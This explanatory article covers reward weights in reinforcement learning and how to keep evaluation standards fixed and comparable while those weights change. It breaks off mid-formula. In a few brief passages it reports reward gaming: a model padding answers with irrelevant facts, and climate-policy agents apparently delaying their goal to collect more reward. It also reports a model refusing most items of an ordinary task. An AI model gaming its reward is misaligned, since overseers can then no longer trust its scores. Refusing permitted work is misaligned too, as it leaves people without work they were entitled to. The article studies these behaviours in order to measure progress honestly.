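# Keeping evaluation standards fixed and comparable while training reward weights are revised

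## Reward weights, weight revisions and evaluation standards

Reward weights are the numbers that set how much each training signal counts when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the answers receive scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and cautious can score the two qualities separately and add the scores, giving one more weight than the other. Developers revise these weights often, and after each revision they want to know whether the model improved. They can't directly use the total reward to judge this, because the revision changed how it is calculated. An evaluation standard is meant to give them a measure of behaviour that stays the same when the weights change. It includes everything that turns a model's behaviour into a reported score, from the test questions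 to the pass mark.

### How a weighted reward trains a model

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already write. OpenAI's post *Expanding on sycophancy* says the company takes a model trained on general text, trains it further on examples of ideal answers, and then begins reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers, and the reward signals rate each one. An update then shifts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. A run may last a few dozen such steps or a few thousand. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run.

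A signal can come from a program that checks the answer against a known solution, or from a reward model, a second network that learns what people tend to prefer from large collections of human ratings. A general-purpose language model can also score the answer against written criteria, known as a rubric; a model used this way is called an LLM judge. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that reward models learn from large, noisy data and can pick up unintended biases, whereas people can read and edit a rubric.

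Each signal is one reward component. The usual way to combine components is a weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

Here r1 is the answer's score on the first component, w1 is that component's reward weight, and R is the total reward used for the update. Penalties are subtracted. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines eight components this way, including correctness and fluency, with weights that add up to 1.

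Suppose a model scores 0.80 on helpfulness and 0.50 on caution. With both weights at 0.5, its reward is 0.65. The developer then decides that helpfulness matters more and changes the weights to 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution. The reward rises to 0.71 even though the model has not changed.

For some training algorithms, even the scale of the total reward is arbitrary. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that this step cancels any constant scaling. Doubling every weight would therefore double the reported reward without changing the training signal.

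### Why developers revise the weights

A weight revision is a change to the weights or to the set of components, either between training runs or during one. Sometimes the developer wants the model to learn something that the old reward ignored. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training models with few processors, describes a search agent that was rewarded only for correct answers and often answered from memory when it should have searched. Verma added a reward for answers that the retrieved text supports, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 likewise used a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*.

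Users can also prompt a revision. Engadget reports in *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* that, after the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI and some users noticed ChatGPT mentioning goblins more and more. The increase was traced to an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it retired the personality in March 2026, removed a reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered the training data.

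A component's reward can also stop improving during training. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on training a model to review scientific papers, reports that the rewards for format and tool use levelled off within the first 100 steps. In a tool-calling experiment by He and colleagues, the correctness reward flattened first, at around step 25 to 30, and only then did the format reward begin to rise rapidly. Once every answer to a prompt gets nearly the same score on a component, GRPO's subtraction of the group mean removes most of that component's influence, and the developer may prefer to give its weight to another component.

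A revision can also repair a reward that the model has learned to exploit. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, trained a small model to explain the decisions of a security policy. The model had to name a minimal set of facts that forced the policy to allow or block a request, and a program could compute every correct answer exactly. Under the first reward, 25 steps of training raised the reward by 0.012 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 58% to 33%. The model had begun to pad its answers with facts that did not matter. Both sets of weights are public:

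| What counts | First reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answers without being forced to | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Includes the relevant facts (recall) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Leaves out irrelevant facts (precision) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Names enough facts to force the decision | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Names exactly a minimal set | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Each surplus fact | none | −0.05 |
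| Each trial request put to the policy | −0.01 | −0.005 |

If a decision has a single minimal set of three facts and the model made no trial requests, an answer that gives those three facts plus two irrelevant ones earns 0.74 under the first reward and 0.34 under the corrected one. The revision cuts this answer's reward by more than half, while a perfect answer earns 1.00 under both. A developer who saw only the average reward before and after the revision could not tell how much of the change came from the new formula.

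The developer also cannot assume that the model will follow the weights. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards that gave one dimension of quality three times the weight of each of two others, but the favoured dimension did not improve. The weighting failed completely with a Llama model; with Qwen2.5 it steered the output somewhat, though not always in the intended direction. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a penalty on long reasoning that began at 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and grew until it cancelled the reward at 16,000. The penalty made the model write less, but it also lowered accuracy on CL-bench, an outside test, from 24.6 to 20.91. Only the outside test showed this loss.

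### Weights that change during a run

Arunkumar and colleagues kept one set of weights for a whole run and revised it before the next. Developers can also change the weights during a run. The simplest way is to follow a preset schedule. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, lowers the weight of an overall-quality score linearly during runs of about 800 steps. Other methods calculate the weights from training progress.

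In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge to score answers separately on each criterion of a rubric. For each group of answers, they estimate how close each criterion is to its maximum, using an average in which the best-rewarded answers count most. This estimate, P, is between 0 and 1. They multiply each criterion's starting weight by (1 − P)², apart from a small smoothing constant, and then rescale the weights to keep their sum the same. This shifts weight from criteria near their maximum to those with more room to improve.

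For the model that scores 0.80 on helpfulness and 0.50 on caution, using those scores as P gives factors of 0.04 and 0.25. Equal starting weights become roughly 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.86 for caution, the opposite of what the developer in the example chose by hand. The weighted score of the same behaviour drops from 0.65 to 0.54.

Another method, from He and colleagues, recomputes the weights for every batch and favours components whose scores still vary a lot relative to their mean. *JudgePanel* (2026) adjusts each weight by the distance between a component's reward and a target. Zhi and colleagues update the weights every four steps and favour components that have recently improved reliably. Different rules can move the same weight in opposite directions. A component stuck at a low score gains weight under Focal Reward but loses it under SPARD if the others are improving.

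When reward weights change during training, a chart of total reward joins points calculated with different formulas, so it cannot show whether changing the weights helped. To test this, Huang and colleagues kept the judge and rubric fixed and compared the finished models on six outside benchmarks. They also tried computing the focal weights once and freezing them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average on the four general benchmarks from 48.62 to 46.04. Equal fixed weights averaged 46.15 on the same four, so in this setting the benefit seems to have come from continually adjusting the weights and hardly at all from their initial values.

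### The parts of an evaluation standard

*DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric, and a model's performance as the average of the metric over the dataset. These are the core of an evaluation standard, but more goes into a reported score. A full standard includes the quality the developer wants to measure, the test items, and the harness, which is the software and settings used to run the model on the items. It also includes a grader (a person, a program or a model) that scores each output, a scoring rule that turns the grades into one number, and a pass mark that sets what number is good enough. A version of the standard is one frozen, identified state of all six parts.

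The harness also affects scores, which is easy to overlook. On 120 items from the security-policy task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly correct answers 58% of the time. Arunkumar and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to drop any fact whose removal left the decision unchanged, and Haiku's score rose to 75%. Claude Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, barely moved from 50%. On 55 of the 120 items, it had twice replied in ordinary prose where the harness required a fixed format, and the harness then ended the attempt with a score of zero. When Sonnet did submit an answer, it was right 92% of the time, so the same model would have scored much higher under a more forgiving harness. Verma found a smaller effect of the same kind. Without any training, the best of several wordings of the search tool's description raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

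Scoring rules matter as much, because the same answers can get very different scores under different rules. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' small models named enough facts to force the decision on 94% of items from policies it had not seen in training, but it named a minimal set on only 48%. Huang and colleagues report that, on hard criteria, a 7-billion-parameter model's mean score was 5.24 out of 10 with fixed weights and 5.71 with their method, while the share of answers above the pass mark rose from 39.2% to 47.4%. Readers who see only the pass rate will probably picture a larger improvement than those who see only the mean.

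### When two scores are comparable

Two scores are comparable when any difference between them must come from the models or from chance. This requires the same standard and the same answered items for both models. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the 120 security-policy items and was exactly right on all 21 that it answered. On those same 21 items, Haiku and Sonnet each scored 76%, compared with 58% and 50% on the full 120, because the 21 were easier than average. Comparing Opus's score with their full-set scores would overstate its lead, so Arunkumar and colleagues compare systems only on shared items, under the same prompt.

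The developer also has to know which models the scores belong to. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, reports the effect of reinforcement learning as the final score minus the starting checkpoint's score. An earlier analysis had used the wrong starting checkpoint. Correcting it moved the reported change on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from −0.78 to +9.47 points, and on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from +40.00 to +1.46. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched, so the mistake showed up in the recorded path to the model file rather than in the scores.

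Scores can differ by chance even when everything else in the comparison is the same. In Arunkumar and colleagues' study, the best small model beat Haiku by 11 points on 64 shared items, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

### The example after retraining

The developer who moved the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 now trains the model with the new weights. After training, the model scores 0.86 on helpfulness and 0.42 on caution.

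| | Helpfulness | Caution | Reward at 0.5/0.5 | Reward at 0.7/0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| After retraining | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.728 |

The reward rose from 0.71 to 0.728 under the new formula but fell from 0.65 to 0.64 under the old one. Both results are correct, and the direction changes because the formulas give caution different weights. The model gained 0.06 on helpfulness and lost 0.08 on caution, which counts as progress only if helpfulness has more than four sevenths of the weight.

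One danger is that the measure changes between the scores being compared. A developer who compares the last reward under the old weights with the latest reward under the new ones will see a rise of 0.078, from 0.65 to 0.728. The change of formula accounts for 0.06 of that rise, before any further training. Scores on a separate test can also change in this way if someone edits the prompt or the harness between the two measurements.

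Freezing the test removes that danger, but the behaviour may still change in ways the test doesn't measure. If the developer's test had covered only helpfulness, it would have shown a gain from 0.80 to 0.86 and no sign of the lost caution. A test can also cover the right quality and still miss a difference in behaviour. Verma describes two versions of the search agent with the same accuracy. One searched and answered from what it found, while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. A test that graded only the final answers would score them equally until the questions went beyond what the second agent had memorised.

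## Why the training reward cannot serve as the standard

To compare two models, a developer has to score both with the same function. Revising the weights changes the function that computes the total reward, as in the example of helpfulness and caution, so the developer cannot tell which model behaves better by comparing totals from before and after the revision.

Any comparison needs a single scoring function. If one teacher counts spelling for a tenth of an essay's mark and another counts it for half, their classes' average marks do not show which class writes better. Some changes to a reward leave the best possible behaviour the same, but most of these still change the total reward.

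A developer can still freeze one set of reward weights and score both models with it. The frozen formula then belongs to an evaluation standard, and the training reward will differ from it after the next revision.

A reward can also change when its weights stay fixed. *Braxlines* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) provides tools for teaching simulated bodies to move. Some of its algorithms take their reward from a second network that keeps learning alongside the agent, so the same movement can earn different rewards early and late in training. Gu and colleagues conclude that reward per episode can't show whether training has converged or how good the final behaviour is. They provide measures that stay fixed throughout training, such as an estimate of how much control the agent has gained over each dimension of its environment.

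### One measure for agents trained on different rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the separation between reward and measure a formal definition. They wanted to explain why evolution made some experiences rewarding to animals, so they call the fixed measure fitness. An agent learns in an environment using a reward function r, and its lifetime produces a history h, the record of what it encountered and did. A fitness function F turns each history into a number. The optimal reward function is then

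r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where E is the average over the environments the agent might face and over chance events within them. The formula never uses the amount of reward the agent collected. One reward function is better than another only if agents that learn from it go on to score higher on F.

The obvious candidate for the training reward r is the fitness function F, with the agent rewarded whenever fitness rises. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that if the search includes this candidate, the optimal reward can never do worse than it. Experiments are needed to find out whether another reward does better.

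In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lives on a grid of six by six squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one time step. Drinking stops its thirst for longer, with a 10% chance at each step that the thirst returns. A thirsty agent cannot eat. F counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, and water adds nothing to it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one differed a good deal from F:

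| State of the agent | Added to F | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the important difference is between the first two rows. A hungry agent gets slightly more reward, by 0.04 per step, if it is not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered too, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst didn't eat often enough.

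The penalty helps because the agent has limited experience to learn from. It uses Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much future reward each action will bring. Given unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it receives, but these agents had only 75,000 steps. If only eating is rewarded, the agent gets nothing for drinking until it has crossed the grid and eaten, and it may need many trips to learn that the drink was useful. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

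Comparing these agents by their training rewards can rank them in the wrong order. In an invented example, an agent trained on the best reward eats ten times in 100 steps, is not thirsty on those ten steps, and is thirsty on half of the other 90. Its total reward is 10 × 0.5 − 45 × 0.05 − 45 × 0.01, or 2.3. A second agent, trained on a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, eats only six times and gets a total reward of 6. The second agent has the higher total reward, but F is 10 for the first and 6 for the second.

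The best reward also depends on the agent's circumstances, even when F stays the same. In another experiment, F counted meals and the agent had to open boxes to get food. When the boxes held food throughout the agent's life, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for each step with a box half open. When food appeared only in the second half of its life, the best reward gave −0.01 for those steps and −0.05 for other steps spent hungry. Both rewards encouraged the agent to open boxes.

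Sorg writes in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) that, in standard practice, one reward function both evaluates an agent and guides its learning. He splits it into a designer's reward, which scores the agent, and an agent's reward, which trains it. In his test, the designer's reward was 1.0 for eating a fish and 0.04 for eating a worm, but to catch a fish the agent first had to carry a worm across the grid. Agents with the best training reward got nearly all their score from worms if they had up to 25,000 steps, and from fish if they had 26,000 or more. At every length he tried, they outscored agents trained on the best version of the designer's own reward.

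Training an agent on a reward that differs from the designer's own helps only because the agent has limits, such as too little time to learn or plan. If the agent could fully maximise any reward, training on the designer's reward would already give the designer the highest possible score. A developer who revises reward weights to help a particular model learn is in the same position as the designer, and needs something other than the revised reward to judge whether the revision helped.

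### OpenAI Five's reward and its ratings

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, shows the separation at a much larger scale. Two teams of five heroes fight until one team destroys the other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves around 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone gives the agent little help in working out which decisions mattered. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also rewarded results that players generally consider good. These are some of the weights:

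| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
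| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

These weights are a poor guide to what the researchers wanted. The researchers penalized killing an enemy to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience. At the start of a game, gaining 833 units of gold earns a hero as much reward as winning. All rewards except the one for winning or losing then shrink by 40% every ten minutes, so after half an hour it takes about 3,860 units to match a win.

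Another setting, called team spirit, controlled how much heroes shared their rewards. At 0, each hero kept its own reward, and at 1, all five received the team's average. If one hero gained 1,000 gold at the start of a game and its teammates gained nothing, its reward would be 6 with team spirit at 0 and 1.2 with team spirit at 1. Low values gave clearer feedback early in training, but the researchers ultimately wanted heroes to act for the whole team.

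The total reward could not have measured progress even if nobody had changed these settings. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two teams' totals always sum to zero. In 80% of training games, the latest agent played against itself, so its average reward across both sides of those games was zero however well it played.

The OpenAI Five team measured progress with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from game results. They first had a pool of 83 reference agents, mostly saved versions of OpenAI Five, play one another to establish their ratings. They set the rating of an agent that played at random to 0. On this scale, a hand-written program that could beat beginners was at about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was at 254. An agent rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins roughly 80%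 of games.

During training, separate computers repeatedly downloaded the latest agent and played it against reference agents, choosing ones rated within 10 points of it when possible. After each game, they updated only the new agent's rating. They recorded a result after 750 games and moved on to the next version. Because the reference ratings stayed constant, a new agent could not gain points merely because the pool's ratings had fallen.

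This rating depends only on game results, so it can be used to compare agents trained on different rewards. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the extra rewards and trained an agent only on winning and losing. It reached a rating of 155, well above the hand-written program, but needed much more experience than an agent with the full reward. The two runs differed in more than the reward, because the win-only agent also gave weight to rewards much further in the future. Four other runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so a gap of that size between agents trained on different rewards would be weak evidence that one reward is better.

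The ratings also had a weakness, because the game changed during the ten months of training. Its publisher released new versions, and the researchers gave the agent more heroes and actions. They updated old agents to run in the latest version, but the ratings of newer agents were inflated because only the newer agents had trained in it.

Berner and colleagues chart OpenAI Five's progress by rating every agent in the final version of the game, which they acknowledge biases the ratings against earlier agents. They believe this bias contributed to the curve's upward turn around the time of a major game update, when the agent also gained control of "buyback", the option to pay for a dead hero's immediate return.

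The chart applies one function to every agent, as a fair comparison requires, and shows how well each would play the final version of Dota 2. Someone who reads it as showing how well the early agents played the game they had learned will overestimate the agent's improvement. Matches against professionals could not show how much the agent improved either, because the opponents, the game version and the restrictions on play all changed between June 2018 and April 2019.

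### A change of reward in a climate model

Wolf (2022) ran into the same problem in a master's thesis, *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*. The agents controlled a simple model of the world with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each year an agent could do nothing, halve economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, or do both. The goal was to reach a carbon-free future without exceeding a carbon limit or letting the economy fall below a minimum.

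Wolf trained agents on three rewards. The first paid more the further the world was from its limits. The second was the same but paid half as much in years when the agent used one policy, and a quarter when it used both. The third paid 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crossing a limit, and nothing otherwise. Wolf had been comparing agents by their average reward, but the three scales had nothing in common. He replaced it with the success rate, the share of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal. DQN is a widely used form of Q-learning with a neural network, and DuelDDQN is a more elaborate version of it:

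| Training reward | DQN, average reward | DQN, success rate | DuelDDQN, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the limits | about 300 | 59% | 65% |
| Distance, with a cost for policies | about 250 | 49% | 57% |
| Reaching the goal only | about 0.2 | 43% | 24% |

The fall in DQN's reward from 300 to 0.2 is almost entirely a change of scale. The success rates did fall, but by much less. As with the hungry and thirsty agent, the agents trained on the reward closest to the success rate, here the third, succeeded least often. This may be partly because Wolf had tuned the learning settings for the first reward and did not retune them for the third.

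The first reward had a flaw that no one could detect from its totals. The agent received reward for every year it spent far from the limits, and the trained agents kept slowing the economy even when they were on course for the goal. Wolf believes they were delaying their arrival to collect more reward.

The success rate is comparable across rewards, but it mixes how good the final agent is with how fast it learned. It counts every episode from the start of training, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up better. Under the first reward, an agent using another method, PPO, earned the highest rewards, around 400, but its success rate was 60%, below DuelDDQN's 65%. Scoring only the finished agents would have separated final quality from learning speed.

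### If the correct reward is the goal

Some researchers would reject the distinction between the training reward and the evaluation measure. Sorg quotes Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, whose reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. On this view, a developer who revises the reward weights is correcting a mistake in how the goal was written down. The new total reward is then the right measure of the new model, and a second measure seems unnecessary.

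If the new weights state the goal correctly, the old weights did not, and the old model's total under them never measured progress towards that goal. The developer should therefore score both models with the new weights, which in the running example means comparing 0.728 with 0.71 and disregarding 0.65. If the developer corrects the weights again next month, both models will need new scores.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that the correct reward is the best one to train on. Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. Wins are rare and come late, so it might help to also reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen. The designer still knows what the correct reward is, and should use it to score the finished program.

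One function could serve as both the training reward and the evaluation standard if the developer never revised it and the model learned as well from it as from any other reward. A developer who keeps adjusting the reward weights does not meet the first condition.

### Driving, where there is no agreed measure

Success is harder to define in driving than in Dota 2, where nobody disputes what winning means. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a good measure of driving would have to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside it. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one weighting serves people's interests better than another.

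They also treat reward design and metric design as largely the same problem. A metric gives each drive a score, G, and rates a driving policy by its average G. In reinforcement learning, G is the sum of the rewards collected during the drive. Where possible, they want the true reward to be equivalent to the main metric used to judge the trained car. Anyone who follows this advice has to settle the metric's weights in order to settle the reward's.

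Those weights implicitly set how often a car can crash before staying parked scores better than driving. Suppose a reward gives 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −9 for crashing. A car that arrives on a share p of its trips and crashes on the rest has an expected reward of p − 9(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.9. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. To lower that limit to one trip in 100,000, the designer would need a crash penalty of 99,999.

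Knox and colleagues made calculations of this kind for nine published reward functions. Seven scored a car that drove halfway to its destination and crashed above one that stayed parked. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, although one was written for a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply. If a developer froze any of the other eight as a standard, the scores would be comparable but might rank a dangerous car above a safe one.

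Official measures are also inadequate as a standard, because they leave out most of what matters in driving. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance a car covers before the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. It also requires a report of every collision, from which people sometimes calculate miles per collision. A nervous safety driver who often takes over can lower miles per disengagement while raising miles per collision.

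This weakens the case for a fixed standard in one respect. Two cars need the same measure, as argued at the start of this section, but that measure may not be a good one. Where people disagree about the goal, a developer may freeze a measure that is just as flawed as the reward it was meant to check. Knox and colleagues suggest testing a measure on pairs of drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, such as the crashed car and the parked one. If the measure ranks such a pair wrongly, the developer knows it is flawed without settling every disagreement about the weights.

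Even without an agreed metric, researchers have not relied on the reward alone. For eight of the driving papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or components until the car drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues note that because the reward keeps changing during this process, designers typically judge the result by some other measure, which may be only their own opinion. Tuning weights against any such measure creates other problems, but an opinion is especially hard to keep constant from one revision to the next.

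Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the true reward separately from any reward added only to help learning, and reporting both totals. In their example, a severe crash penalty can teach a car that is just learning to drive never to move. The designer could start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The true reward would keep the full penalty throughout, so the designer could use it to score early and late versions of the car on the same terms.

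A designer may learn something about the goal by watching a trained car. If the measure includes progress but leaves out comfort, for instance, the car may accelerate and brake so hard that nobody wants to ride in it. The designer then has good reason to add comfort to both the measure and the reward. The earlier cars also need new scores, because their old ones did not include comfort.

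## Comparing reward scores from different versions

A revision can replace the reward model behind a component as well as change the component's weight. A developer who collects new human ratings may train a new reward model on them, and that model may score the same answers differently. If the average score then rises from 2.0 to 2.6, the answers may be better, the scale may be different, or both.

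### The arbitrary zero point

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training looks for scores that predict their choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

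Adding a constant C to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the difference between any two scores, because (r(a) + C) − (r(b) + C) = r(a) − r(b). Every prediction stays the same, so the human choices give no reason to prefer one value of C over another, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

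To compare checkpoints across two versions of a reward model, a developer can keep a frozen set of reference answers and score them with both versions:

| Checkpoint | Reward model | Checkpoint's average | References' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | Version 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

B's raw score is 0.6 higher than A's. But the reference answers' scores rose by 0.8 between versions even though the answers did not change, and A beats the references by a larger margin than B does. If every answer beat its reference by the average margin, version 1 would predict that A wins 69% of comparisons with the references, and version 2 would predict that B wins 65%. The prompt constants cancel only if the references and the checkpoints answer the same prompts.

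*Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains that arbitrary constants also make the median or minimum of several reward models' scores meaningless if each model has its own constants. Its remedy is a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A score of zero then roughly represents an average answer in that model's training data, so if the next version learns from better answers, its zero will represent a higher quality.

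### Why the unit may still differ

Subtracting the references' score corrects for different zero points, but scores from different versions can still be on different scales. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that raters prefer the higher-scoring response, but each version estimates those odds from its own data. If one version's raters agree with each other less often, the same gap in quality will produce a smaller gap in scores. A training penalty on large scores also shrinks the gaps.

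Two versions can rank every pair of answers the same way and still use different units. If version 2's score differences are half as large as version 1's, B's lead of 0.6 over the references would be 1.2 on version 1's scale, which would put B ahead of A. The developer needs evidence about the units before choosing A, for example from using both versions to score a second set of fixed answers that are better than the references.

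*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts independently trained judges on a common scale by subtracting a mean from each judge's scores and dividing by a scale factor. It sets both using calibration data kept separate from training and the final evaluation. Rescaling of this kind cannot correct errors that depend on the answer, so a judge that overrates long answers will still overrate them.

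Even within one version, equal increases in score may also reflect very different gains in quality. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, raising an answer's chance of beating a good reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the score, though people would hardly notice the difference. Raising it from 50% to 90% adds only 2.2.

An average of such scores can therefore favor a checkpoint that wins less often. Suppose one checkpoint has a 50% chance of beating the first of two references and a 99.9% chance of beating the second, while another has a 90% chance against each. The first checkpoint has the higher average score lead over the references (3.45 versus 2.20) but the lower expected win rate (75% versus 90%). The developer should check the win rate as well as the average.

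### Nominal and effective weights

Even when the scores keep their scale, the weights written in the formula, called nominal weights, may not show how much each component counts. A component's effective weight, meaning its influence on the total, also depends on how much its scores vary. For example, a component that gives every answer 0.9 cannot affect which answer gets the highest total, however large its nominal weight.

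For uncorrelated components, each component's pull is its weight times its standard deviation. If helpfulness and caution both have a weight of 0.5 and their standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.1, their pulls are 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of 4 to 1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give them equal pull.

In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases a variable's declared importance was very different from its actual influence, and correlations in the data often meant that no choice of weights could produce the declared importance. A frozen evaluation standard that averages several benchmarks has the same weakness, because the benchmark with the widest range of scores can largely decide the ranking.

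Correlations affect the pull because the variance of the total includes the covariances between components, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) sets out for GRPO. For two components with spreads s1 and s2 and correlation ρ:

Var(R) = w1²·s1² + w2²·s2² + 2·w1·w2·s1·s2·ρ

Suppose the more helpful answers tend to be less cautious, with a correlation of −0.5. If the two scores have equal weights, and standard deviations of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for caution, the correlation between caution and the total is about −0.28. The answers with the highest totals are then less cautious than average, and GRPO reinforces them even though caution has a positive weight.

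The spreads also change during training. A component that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail has a spread of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 80% the spread is 0.4, and at 99% it is 0.1. If helpfulness is such a component and the spread of caution stays at 0.1, raising the helpfulness pass rate from 80% to 99% reduces its pull from four times that of caution to the same as caution's, even though the weights stay the same.

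Differences of scale alone can leave a reward component with little influence on training. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward between 0 and 1, based on voting among the model's own answers, with a measure of the model's certainty that uses a different scale. When the two were added directly, certainty outweighed the voting reward in the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. GDPO, a common remedy described in *Decomposer* (2026), normalises each component within the group of answers to a prompt before applying the weights and adding the results.

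Normalising gives every reward component the same spread, even when its differences are trivial. Suppose four answers score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 for format, while another four score 1, 1, 1 and 0 for correctness. After normalisation, the lowest answer in each group gets −1.73, so losing 0.01 for format counts as much as getting the answer wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that when the rewards were noisy and close together, training worked better without dividing by the standard deviation.

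Reward components may also remain unequal in their influence on training across a batch of prompts. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealised normalisation, a component's contribution to the squared training signal is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. A component that varies in 80 of 100 groups contributes four times as much as one that varies in 20.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight away from reward components near their maximum, as Focal Reward does. In the simplest version, average scores of 0.9 for format and 0.5 for correctness give multipliers of 0.1 and 0.5. If an answer scores 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average in format and 1 below in correctness, training would make it more likely under equal weights but less likely under the adjusted ones. The method beat GDPO on correctness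 in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, though each configuration was trained only once.

To show that the trade-off was the same in two runs, the developer therefore needs each component's spread within groups, the correlations between components, and the normalisation method, as well as the nominal weights.

### Reward changes that keep the best policy

Some revisions change every score without changing which policy is best. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means how it answers prompts. For example, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's expected total by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

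Another is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

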